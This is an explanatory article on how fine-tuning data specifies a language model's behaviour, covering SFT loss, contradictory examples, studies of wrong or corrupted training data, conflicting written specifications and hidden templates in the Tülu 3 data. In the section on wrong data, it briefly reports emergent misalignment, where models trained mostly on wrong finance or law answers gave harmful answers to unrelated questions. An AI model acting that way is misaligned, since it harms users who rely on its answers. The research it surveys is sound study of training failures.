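# Fine-tuning data quality as a behavioural specification

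## How a training set specifies behaviour

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on examples of the behaviour its developers want. A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it on a vast body of general text, mostly from the web. After this stage, called pre-training, the model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions, declines some requests and writes in a recognisable style.

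Much of post-training consists of training the model on example conversations. The people who assemble these usually have a purpose, such as better arithmetic or politer refusals, but the model learns that purpose only to the extent that the examples reflect it. In that sense, a training set is a behavioural specification, a statement of how the model should act, whether or not its creators intended every part of it.

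### From a conversation to a training example

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Each example pairs a prompt with a response, usually formatted as a conversation in which every message has a role. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the three traditional roles. An optional system message comes first and holds standing instructions that the person chatting does not see. The user message holds what that person typed, and the assistant message holds the reply.

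The model takes a single sequence of tokens, so a program called the chat template converts the conversation into one. It adds an opening marker before each message, which names the role, and a closing marker after it. When someone uses the trained model, the template ends with an open, empty assistant turn, which the model fills until it generates the closing marker. Different model families use different markers.

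Training software normally masks the prompt and computes the loss only on the assistant's tokens, so the model learns to produce replies but not to predict what users type. In conversations with several turns, some trainers include only the last reply in the loss, while others include every reply. If they include every reply, the model learns to imitate a careless answer in the second turn of a long conversation as much as the polished answer at the end.

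### The stages, and where the data come from

Preference fine-tuning usually follows SFT and works from comparisons. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each item of preference data records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. In the classic method, developers use these records to train a reward model to score responses. Under the usual formula, the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. The assistant then generates its own responses, called rollouts, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Other methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs. A further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the judge with a check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem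 is right.

Preference data specify behaviour more loosely than SFT examples do. As Lambert points out, the chosen response only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong. Judges also tend to favour longer answers, certain formatting, agreement with the user's existing beliefs, and even good openings, without being instructed to. These biases pass easily into the final model.

The amount of data used in fine-tuning has changed a great deal. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an openly documented 2024 recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models and then train a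 single model to combine their skills. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, used nine specialists.

A million examples are too many to write by hand, so teams merge public collections, buy human work from vendors, and use existing models to write prompts, answer them, rate the answers and filter the results. The Tülu 3 set is mostly model-written, with responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B among others. A smaller contract for human preference data might cost about $500,000 and arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Each source has its own conventions. Lambert gives the example of two popular maths collections, NuminaMath and MetaMath. One puts the final answer in a box and the other puts it after a fixed phrase, presumably without either team thinking of this as a decision about behaviour. Training on both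 can give worse results than training on one.

### What the loss asks for

Training adjusts the model so as to lower a number, the loss. For SFT the loss is the negative log-probability of the response tokens. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) writes it as an average over the T tokens of a response:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | prompt and earlier response tokens)

If the model gives every token of the response a probability near 1, the loss is near zero. A token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum before the division by T. This sum is the negative log-probability of the whole response, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply and logarithms turn products into sums.

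Now suppose a shop's records contain ten requests for a refund, word for word the same. Clerks granted seven of them with one fixed sentence and denied three with another sentence of equal length. Nothing in the prompts separates the seven from the three. The two sentences differ from their first token, so the whole uncertainty sits there, and once that token is out the rest follows at practically no loss. Write p for the probability with which the model grants the refund. The average loss per request, with the log-probabilities summed over the response, is

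L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The slope of the loss is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.7, so the model does best by matching the frequency in the data. The loss at that point is still 0.61 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), and further training on these ten examples cannot reduce it.

| Probability of granting | Average loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
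|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.78 |

SFT loss always splits into an unavoidable part and an excess. Lambert derives it as the entropy of the data, which training cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which is zero only when the two distributions agree. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) gives the divergence for two possible answers as a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), where a is the probability of one answer in the data and b is the model's probability of that answer. The last column of the table uses this formula with a = 0.7. A model that granted every refund with probability 1 would have an infinite loss on the three denials.

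Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model on ten identically worded refund requests, of which its clerks granted seven and denied three, and the model learns those proportions. If the shop samples answers according to the model's probabilities, three in ten customers are denied for no reason anyone could give them, and two customers with the same request get different answers 42% of the time. If the shop always uses the most likely answer, every customer gets a refund and the three denials have no effect on the answers. Had the clerks denied six of the ten, the same rule would deny every customer. The clerks may have followed a sensible policy based on a purchase date that was left out of the prompts, but neither method recovers that policy.

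The 0.7 holds only without other constraints, and in practice there are several. Response length is one that is easy to overlook. If the denial were four times as long as the grant, and the trainer averaged the loss within each response as in the formula above, the deciding token of a grant would weigh four times as much as that of a denial, and the optimum would move to 0.90. Trainers may also reweight rare cases on purpose, and other examples in the set affect the same parameters. Training can also stop short of the optimum. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* that models still got about 15% of their own training items wrong after the loss had settled.

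*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) gives some direct evidence that a model's preferences follow the frequency of answers in its training data. It reports on very small models trained on true answers mixed with false ones that were consistent with each other. The models preferred the false answer in 52.8% of test pairs when half the training answers were false, 72.2% when 60% were false, and 90.4% when 80% were false. These percentages measure how often a model rated the false answer as more likely than the true one, not how often it would give the false answer. They therefore exceed the share of false answers in the training data, much as the output of a model that always gave its most likely answer would.

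A finished assistant's answers can be far more lopsided than the data used in any one training stage. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested a model that was prompted to spread its answers in stated proportions. For every set of proportions, the model gave the same answer in more than 94% of calls, even though the sampling setting left its probabilities unchanged. The study tested prompting rather than SFT on mixed examples, but it is a reason not to assume that a released model's behaviour will match the proportions in its SFT data.

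Preference training is one plausible reason, because it can turn a seven-to-three disagreement that SFT preserves into near unanimity. If seven judges in ten prefer the grant to the denial, a reward model that fits them exactly scores the grant higher by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. On Lambert's derivation, the best policy multiplies the starting odds by e^(0.85/β). If the SFT model grants with probability 0.7, the best policy grants with probability 0.84 when β = 1 and more than 0.999 when β = 0.1. Real runs stop before reaching this optimum.

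### The sense in which data are a specification

Engineers who work on safety-critical software described training data as a form of specification before chat assistants existed. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) observes that a learned model has no design specification, because nobody designs its parameters, and that the training data serve as a large, indirect part of one. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) says that data could count as detailed requirements for the intended behaviour. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), drawing on the software engineer Christian Kästner, notes that the learned behaviour can therefore be wrong even if the learning algorithm contains no error. The mistake is then in the specification, and searching the training code for bugs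 will not find it.

A set of examples specifies the cases it covers exactly, down to the punctuation, but it usually doesn't show where a behaviour should stop. The ten refund requests more or less settle how to handle that request, but not what to do when the customer has lost the receipt, writes in Portuguese, wants store credit, or asks for the refund on somebody else's behalf. A person writing rules would at least notice that a limit was missing, whereas nothing in a set of examples shows where one should be.

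*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that SFT raises the likelihood of the responses in the data and disregards plausible alternatives. Since probabilities sum to one, raising one response lowers the rest, but the loss does not distinguish alternatives that would have been just as good from ones that would have been disastrous. Preference pairs have the advantage of including rejected responses, but they only cover failures that someone thought to include.

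A model's behaviour outside the covered cases depends on how it generalises what it learned to new prompts, and that depends on more than the data. Lambert describes a 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models followed written directions through city streets. Training used compass directions such as north and east, and the test used left and right. SFT lowered per-step accuracy on the test from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning on the same task raised it to 91.8%. A model could succeed in training either by learning a fixed link from instruction phrases to compass words or by learning to navigate, and no training case required it to distinguish the two.

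### Written specifications

Developers also describe the behaviour they want in written documents. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude describes the character and values the company is aiming for. An early version of Anthropic's method used a list of principles. The later constitution is longer and also gives the reasoning behind the principles.

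A written specification can state a limit, give the reason for it, and cover a case that has never come up, all of which examples do badly. A software developer who runs into a refusal can look up whether it is intended. With only a training set, the developer would have to infer the rule from thousands of conversations, some of which may conflict, though written specifications can contain conflicts too.

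A published document affects a model only if the developer applies it, through responses written to fit it, instructions for the people who compare responses, a reward, or text in the system message. Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character, has said that Anthropic uses supervised learning with the constitution as a guide. Outsiders know little beyond that. Lambert says that nobody outside OpenAI can tell exactly how its Model Spec translates into data collection, and that how much effort a developer puts into making a model follow its document is a major unknown. If the document and the examples differ, SFT trains the model only on the examples, but the document is still useful for checking them.

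### Does fine-tuning only select?

Fine-tuning data may matter less than this suggests. On a rival view, pre-training determines nearly everything a model can do, and fine-tuning only selects from it. The best-known statement of this view is in *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, who trained a pre-trained model to follow instructions well with 1,000 examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pre-training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with users.

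The hypothesis has had some support since. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that its terms were too vague to test. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program can use the model's weights. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so they build short programs from compressed training data, small sets of extra parameters or prompts, and report the lengths as upper bounds. They tested maths, translation and instruction following, and for some of these tasks a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) collects earlier findings that also support the hypothesis, including that SFT mostly shifts the probabilities of stylistic tokens and that attempts to teach new knowledge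 at this stage make models hallucinate more.

Lambert argues that the hypothesis fits the light, chat-centred fine-tuning of 2023 but not much since. A thousand examples can raise scores on chat benchmarks, but the gains do not always carry over to harder abilities. Through reinforcement learning on maths problems, pre-trained models can learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of other reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. He also cites OLMoE, a small open model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed essentially only the post-training. That gain could also fit the view that post-training selects abilities already in the base model, and Lambert himself thinks post-training largely draws out what is already there. The measurements by Vergara-Browne and colleagues also offer support to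 both sides. Before post-training, getting the best performance out of a model could take programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training shortened these programs by several orders of magnitude, so whatever it selects, the selection can involve a lot of information.

Whether fine-tuning teaches new behaviour or only selects from what a pre-trained model could already do matters less here than it first appears, because a specification is meant to select one behaviour from many. For example, a model could write a sentence granting a refund or one refusing it before anyone fine-tuned it, and the training set specifies which to write. If anything, data quality matters more on the selection view, because where 1,000 examples settle a model's manner, ten bad ones are 1% of the specification. The selection view is right that pre-training fills the gaps, so two different pre-trained models fine-tuned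 on the same examples need not behave the same way in cases the examples leave out.

The first cases below cover faults in the examples themselves: contradictions, hidden templates, habits copied from model-written text, and ordinary-looking data with side effects. The next cover the proportions in which examples appear, and the last cover the test sets and records developers need to notice these problems.

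## Contradictory examples and the training items a model fails to learn

A model can't learn to reproduce all ten of the shop's refund decisions, however long it is trained, because the ten requests are identical but seven were granted and three denied. Xue and colleagues looked for examples like these in real fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned models and then tested them on the same examples to see which ones the models had failed to learn, and why.

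### Retesting models on their own training data

A fine-tuned model rarely repeats a training response word for word, so a tester has to decide which free-text answers match it. Xue and colleagues avoided this by turning each training example into a multiple-choice question, with the original response as the correct option alongside several plausible wrong ones. In their illustration, the prompt asks what deep learning is, and the correct option describes it as a machine learning method based on neural networks. The wrong options describe it as a rule-based system, a reinforcement learning method and a traditional statistical method. They trained the model on the original examples until the loss settled and used the questions only for testing.

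The model answered each question five times, and an item counted as unlearned if the share of correct answers was below 0.2. With five runs, that means the model got it wrong every time. A model that guessed at random among four options on each run would get all five wrong in only 24% of cases (0.75 to the fifth power). The test therefore tends to pick out items on which the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, and it misses many on which the model is guessing.

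Across ten datasets, models failed to learn an average of 15.3% ± 2.1% of the training items, and they tended to fail on the same items when the researchers changed the random seed. The researchers examined the 1,000 most consistent failures and distinguished five causes.

| Cause | Typical sign | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model could not answer before fine-tuning either | 18.7% |
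| Forgetting | Accuracy on early training data falls as later data come in | 17.4% |
| Too little training | Accuracy still rises with more passes through the data | 14.6% |
| Conflict within the training data | Similar prompts have incompatible responses | 14.1% |
| Conflict with the base model | The model confidently gave a different answer before fine-tuning | 13.2% |

The shares add up to 78%, so about a fifth of the failures remain unexplained. If the same shares hold for unlearned items in general, the model fails to learn roughly 2% of all training items because of conflicts within the data.

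The multiple-choice format limits what these figures can show. Picking a sentence out of four is easier than writing it, so an item can count as learned even if the model would never produce that response in a conversation. A model can also have learned the response but choose the wrong option because of the question format. The figures also depend on how plausible the wrong options are. Finally, a choice between four statements of fact hardly tests tone, length or readiness to decline a request, which are much of what fine-tuning is meant to teach.

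Another problem is that the test treats the training response as correct by definition. If an annotator (a person who writes or labels training examples) entered the wrong capital city, a model that keeps giving the right one counts as having failed to learn the item, even though its developers should want that result.

On the refund requests, this test would flag the minority side of the contradiction, though the mistake may be on the other side. Suppose the options include granting and denying, and the model grants with probability 0.7 and denies with probability 0.3. Each of the three denials then has a 17% chance (0.7 to the fifth power) of being counted as unlearned, while each of the seven grants has a 0.2% chance. If the model always picks its most likely answer, all three denials fail and all seven grants pass.

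### How Xue and colleagues repaired conflicts

To find conflicts within a dataset, Xue and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They flagged every pair of examples whose similarity exceeded a threshold, then used a large language model to classify each example in the pair as correct or wrong. They removed the examples it classified as wrong. If it classified both as correct, they kept both but put them in different groups so that the two never appeared in the same mini-batch, the small set of examples used to compute one update. They reassessed the groups periodically during training.

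They tried this on question-answering data drawn from four public collections. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No repair | Deletion only | Grouping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 82.3 | 83.8 | 84.5 | 85.1 |
| Qwen-14B | 84.5 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 81.8 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | 83.6 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 86.5 |

The gains are small but similar in all four models, though the table has no error margins. Grouping did better than deletion, which Xue and colleagues attribute to deletion discarding useful examples.

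It is less clear why grouping helps. Grouping changes the order in which the model sees the examples, but not the total loss over the dataset or the proportion of answers that minimises it. Two identical refund requests with opposite outcomes push the model towards the same compromise whether it sees them together or an hour apart. Grouping may make the updates more stable, but it does not remove the contradiction. The published algorithm also does not check whether the two responses disagree, so it would separate two rewordings of one question even if they had the same correct answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from spreading out near-identical questions.

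### Four sources of conflict

The right repair depends on why two examples disagree, and a similarity score contains no information about that.

Annotators sometimes misread a request, click the wrong button or misremember a rule, and would correct the label if a colleague pointed out the mistake.

People also disagree after careful thought, for example about how blunt feedback on a first novel should be, and pointing out the other label doesn't change their minds. This disagreement looks much like error. If three annotators label every refund request and each independently makes a mistake one time in ten, they will split on 27% of the requests even though every request has a right answer. Having more labels per item helps distinguish error from considered disagreement. With 20 labels per item, mistakes at that rate produce splits of around 18 to 2, while a question on which people are divided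 60 to 40 produces splits of around 12 to 8. Teams often summarise agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus that expected agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A low kappa shows that annotators differ, but not whether they were careless or divided.

Some examples were correct when they were written but are now out of date. If the shop shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30 in March, the February conversations demonstrate the wrong policy. Agreement statistics from the time would still look excellent, because the clerks were careful and followed the same policy. Training order matters because a model can forget what it learned earlier. When Xue and colleagues trained a model on summarisation data in sequence, its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a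 reference text, was 0.41 on the first tenth of the data and 0.61 on the last tenth. Shuffling the data and repeating the neglected parts raised the first score to 0.53. Forgetting would be useful for outdated examples, and shuffling and repeating them would presumably bring back the old policy.

Finally, an example can conflict with what the base model learned in pre-training rather than with another example, so this is not strictly a contradiction. Xue and colleagues looked for such conflicts by prompting the base model before fine-tuning and flagging items where it favoured a different answer from the training response with high confidence. They also compared 35,000 fine-tuning items with passages from the pre-training text of OLMo 2, an open model. A GPT model classified 14.5% of the items as conflicting with those passages and a further 19.3% as having no counterpart in them.

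Their remedy was to pre-train the models further on a mixture of general text and retrieved documents about the disputed facts. This raised the accuracy of Qwen and LLaMA 2 models on four knowledge tests by 1.6 to 2.8 points. On OLMo 2, it shifted individual answers as intended but lowered the results on all six broad benchmarks by 1.2% to 8.1%.

Some of the example conflicts have little to do with false beliefs. In one, the base model tends to give 16, the figure in the EU's data protection rules, as the age limit for protecting minors' data, while the training example gives 14 for China. Each figure is correct in its own jurisdiction, so two training examples that omitted the jurisdiction would contradict each other without either being wrong. In another, the base model favours string theory as an approach to quantum gravity, while the training data favour loop quantum gravity. Physicists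 disagree about which is right, so training the model to switch theories doesn't correct an error.

### Why contradictions reward cues

In an otherwise identical version of the shop's records, only the three customers whom the clerks turned away wrote "please". The word did not influence the clerks, but a model that denies every request containing "please" and grants the rest reproduces all ten responses, and its loss falls from 0.61 nats to zero. Even an imperfect cue lowers the loss a good deal. If one of the seven successful customers had also written "please", the average loss would fall to 0.22.

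If the clerks had granted all ten requests, the model could have reached zero loss by always granting them, and learning about "please" would not have lowered the loss further. When examples contradict each other, the sensible policy leaves some loss, which the model can remove by learning any feature of the prompt that happens to match the outcome.

In a small set, such features turn up by chance. A word that appears at random in half of all requests has about a 1 in 500 chance of lining up perfectly with the ten decisions, in one direction or the other. A request has hundreds of features a model could use, including its punctuation, length and greeting, so one or two perfect cues would not be surprising. Such features rarely arise by chance in a large set, but habits can still produce them. For example, the strictest clerk might handle the requests that come through the website, where the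 web form adds "Dear Sir or Madam".

The purchase date would lower the loss in the same way, and for a good reason. If a prompt contains both the date and a word that happens to be correlated with it, the loss does not favour the date over the word. Real training data have also taught models such cues, as the next section describes.

### How much wrong data it takes

The refund records contain the same request with different outcomes. More often, a dataset mixes good and bad answers to different questions, and the prompts don't indicate which sort to expect. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law. They varied the share of wrong answers in each set from 10% to 90%. The coding sets contained only obvious errors, while the other subjects had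 some sets with obvious errors and some with subtle ones. A language model then graded each fine-tuned model's answers to about 100 new questions. The table shows the percentage graded poor or dangerous after training with obvious errors.

| Wrong answers in training | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
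| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

The share of bad answers stays well below the share of wrong training data until wrong data are in a large majority. The testers sampled at temperature 0, where the model gives its most likely token at each step, so the switch to bad answers should come at around 50% wrong data, by the previous section's reasoning about majorities. It came somewhat later, plausibly because GPT-4o already answered most of these questions well and the wrong examples had to overcome that. Subtle errors seemed to do less damage in law, where training on 75% subtly wrong answers produced only 10% bad ones, though a grader that misses subtle errors would give the same result.

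Ouyang and colleagues write in the abstract that performance degrades dramatically when 10% to 25% of the data is wrong, but in the results section they call the effect of the same amounts insignificant. For harmful answers, the table supports the results section.

The top grades support the abstract better. The grader rated 89 of the original GPT-4o's finance answers excellent, compared with 16 after fine-tuning with 10% obvious errors and 17 with 50%. Since the drop was nearly the same at both error rates, it probably came from something else, such as a plainer style in all the training answers. A model fine-tuned on entirely correct answers would have settled this, but the study uses the original GPT-4o as its baseline instead.

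A smaller problem is that Ouyang and colleagues attribute the correctness labels to three experts in one place and to OpenAI in another. Some table entries are also plainly wrong. The thresholds are best treated as rough. Models trained mostly on wrong answers about finance or law also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment, which has its own section below.

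### Corruption that follows a rule

The share of bad data also predicts behaviour poorly because models learn some faults much faster than others. Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, tested this on 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. They corrupted a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the responses in a set of 11,265 instruction examples and left the prompts unchanged. Two corruptions were structural and reversed the order of either the words or the characters. The other two kept the language intact but changed the content. One substituted the response to a different prompt, and the other contradicted the request, such as by naming the three smallest countries when the prompt asked for the three largest.

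When only a quarter of the training responses were reversed, the models reversed nearly all of their answers to new questions. They would have reversed about 25% if they had matched the frequency in the data, and almost none if they had always chosen the more common form. The grader accepted any jumbled word order as a match, so it could have overcounted reversals, but a check on one model, Phi-4 Mini, supports the result. When the researchers put its reversed answers back in order, their overlap with the reference answers in two-word sequences was almost as high after 25% corruption as after 100% (scores of 14.9 and 16.8). This would be very unlikely if most of the answers had been in normal order to begin with. The study did not test why a quarter of the data had such an effect, but the result is a clear exception to the rule that a model's behaviour follows the proportions in its data.

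Corrupting the content of answers had a different effect. The tendency to contradict the request levelled off at about 70%, and within the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families the larger models picked it up more readily. Irrelevant answers became dominant only when they made up the whole training set, and when they made up a quarter of it the models still answered about 80% of questions correctly. This is probably because a model can apply reversal or contradiction to any prompt, while a response borrowed at random follows no rule it could learn. If so, a careless annotator who makes scattered mistakes does less harm than a conscientious one who has misunderstood the instructions. The experiment used no share below 25%, so it does not show how models of this size respond to the few per cent of errors that a developer might hope to have.

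Examples can also interfere with each other even when their prompts differ and all the answers are meant to be right. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Inverse Data Outperforms*, took 1,000 questions with worked reasoning and had a model write a reversed version of each. If the original asks for the energy of a gas molecule at a given temperature, the reversed one asks for the temperature given the energy. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the original set, the reversed set, or both. The table gives average accuracy on three maths and science tests.

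| Training data | 3B model | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original | 25.9% | 42.6% | 50.6% |
| 1,000 reversed | 27.5% | 46.6% | 57.4% |
| 500 pairs | 24.5% | 40.3% | – |
| All 2,000 | 23.1% | 31.5% | 53.6% |

The full mixture gave the two smaller models their worst results, and doubling its size made those results worse. The 14-billion-parameter model did better on the mixture than on the original questions alone, so larger models may be able to handle the mixture.

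Deng and colleagues suggest that the two directions send conflicting signals. As evidence, they compared the probabilities the trained models gave to the right response and to the response to the reversed question. After mixed training, the gap was only 0.05 to 0.1 nats per token. But even 0.05 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over a 1,000-token response, so the right response would still be vastly more likely. A further round of training on preference pairs, with the wrong-direction response as the rejected one, raised the 7B model from 31.5% to 38.6%, still short of what either set achieved alone. No human checked the reversed examples, and the prompts differ in a relevant way, so the study is weak evidence about true contradictions, but it does show that adding a second set of useful examples can lower performance.

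### When the written rules conflict

If the principles in a written specification conflict, annotators who follow it faithfully will still contradict each other. Suppose the shop tells its clerks to be generous with loyal customers and to refuse refunds after 30 days. When a customer who has shopped there for ten years writes to ask for a refund on day 35, one clerk can grant it and another can refuse, each following a rule.

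Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user about to address the board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will save 50%. Doing the task as given conflicts with serving the business.

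Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer on two values, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the scores across models for each value and used the larger of the two as their measure of disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

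Zhang and colleagues then had three judge models decide, by majority vote, whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. In a random sample of requests, all five models failed on the same 1.1%. This rose to 5.1% for requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with each other, and to 9.7% in the band with the most disagreement. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other and wording open to several readings.

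The inference is reasonable, but the percentages are uncertain. The five models come from one developer and may share a fault. Answers that the judges called ambiguous counted as failures. The judges agreed only about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 implies that chance alone would have produced about 48% agreement. If a single judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, all five models would have failed on 49.4% of the requests with high disagreement.

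Permissive rules can cause difficulty, as conflicting ones do. On 17.9% of the requests that divided the OpenAI models, all five answers passed. The document allows quite different behaviour on these requests, so two annotators could write incompatible examples that would both pass review.

### Finding contradictions and deciding what to do

A developer can easily find contradictions between examples with identical prompts by grouping the examples by prompt and reading every group in which the responses differ. Similarity search works for reworded prompts, but it should compare only the prompts, and a separate check should test whether the responses are compatible. A million examples form about 500 billion pairs, so the search has to be limited to each prompt's nearest neighbours. It will miss contradictory responses to a long email and a three-word message that ask for the same thing.

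Retesting the trained model on its own training data produces another list of items to check. It helps to sample free-text answers as well as multiple-choice ones, and to read each failed item together with its neighbours, since the mistake may be in a neighbouring item. Testing the base model before fine-tuning identifies items where its confident answer differs from the data. Some of these will be the facts the developer most wants to teach, and others will be errors in the training set.

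Several people should then relabel a sample of the suspect examples without seeing the old labels, using the current policy and exactly the input the model will see. If clerks who had the order record agreed, but annotators with only the prompt cannot decide, the prompt lacks information the decision depends on.

Relabelling is right for annotation mistakes and for examples that follow an old policy. If nobody can say what the right response is, deleting the example is safer than guessing. If principles in the specification conflict, someone has to decide which takes priority before relabelling starts, or the annotators will reproduce the conflict at further expense.

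If both responses are right in their own circumstances, the prompt should include the detail that distinguishes them, such as the purchase date, the country or the customer's history. This only works if the deployed model also receives that detail. A shop that does not supply purchase dates to the live model could instead replace all ten responses with one that asks when the customer bought the item, which removes the contradiction and is probably what a good clerk would do.

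Disagreement is worth keeping when the developer would accept two people getting different answers to the same request, as with a birthday poem but not a refund. On contested questions, a single response that sets out the main positions is usually better than a mixture of partisan ones. The individual votes are still worth storing, especially in preference data. From a recorded vote of seven to three, a reward model can learn that the grant is moderately better, by a score of 0.85 in the earlier example. If the records hold only the majority's choice, the fit keeps improving as the gap between the scores widens, without limit.

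After the contradictory examples are repaired and the model is retrained, a test can show whether it still relies on irrelevant cues it learned from them. The tester adds "please" to a refund request, changes nothing else, and checks whether the decision changes.

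## Hidden templates in the open Tülu 3 training data

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answers the question "Is 5+8=13?" with "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a grid of small, correct sums. Haiku rejected most of them, except those in which the two numbers were equal or one was twice the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model, also rejected many, in a less regular pattern.

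They then asked Haiku about 2+5=7 in some 60 wordings, 20 times each. It said no every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Putting brackets around 2+5 also stopped the denials. A few of the "No" answers were correct, such as those to "Is 2+5≠7?", but most denied a sum that Haiku could obviously do. A model writes its reply from left to right, so it writes "No" before it writes the sum, and something in the wording seems to make "No" likely whatever the numbers are. Haiku seems to rely on a cue in the wording, as a model trained on the refund records could come to rely on "please".

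Anthropic does not publish Claude's training data, so outsiders cannot search it for the examples responsible. Murray and colleagues therefore did their tracing on Tülu 3, whose developers published all of its training data. The paper's title refers to how developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, or chunks, each made for one purpose. Every collection has its own wording and layout, and a model can learn to behave differently depending on which collection a prompt resembles.

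Researchers call the general problem shortcut learning. A model learns to rely on an artefact of the training set that happens to predict the right output, instead of the feature its developers intended. The intended feature is clear in the classic cases, but Murray and colleagues point out that it is often unclear for an assistant, because no simple feature of a prompt determines when to write code, contradict the user or offer sympathy.

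### What Tülu 3 contains

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) made Tülu 3, a family of models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. They released the data, the training code and a checkpoint (a saved copy) of each model after every stage. An outsider can therefore search the data for the examples behind a behaviour, retrain a model without them, and see at which stage the behaviour appears or fades.

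The SFT set has 939,344 examples.

| Purpose | Main sources | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Model-written problems, OpenMathInstruct 2, NuminaMath-TIR | 334,252 | 35.6% |
| Coding | Evol CodeAlpaca, model-written Python tasks | 142,275 | 15.1% |
| General chat | WildChat, No Robots, OpenAssistant | 116,872 | 12.4% |
| Safety and non-compliance | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix, CoCoNot | 110,983 | 11.8% |
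| Knowledge | FLAN v2, SciRIFF, TableGPT | 104,982 | 11.2% |
| Languages other than English | Aya | 100,000 | 10.6% |
| Exact instructions | Model-written tasks | 29,980 | 3.2% |

To choose this mixture, Lambert and colleagues first built a separate mixture for each skill, keeping whatever scored best on that skill regardless of the other scores. They then merged these mixtures and added, removed or shrank collections until the weaker skills improved. They also removed items that overlapped with their test questions. This is a sensible way to raise benchmark scores, but it can leave in habits that don't affect any benchmark.

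After SFT came direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that skip the reward model. The 8-billion-parameter model used 271,409 pairs and the 70-billion one 334,302. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 30,000 prompts with checkable answers. (The rounder totals given earlier, from Lambert's textbook, are too high for the preference pairs and too low for the last stage.)

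### How SURF finds failures

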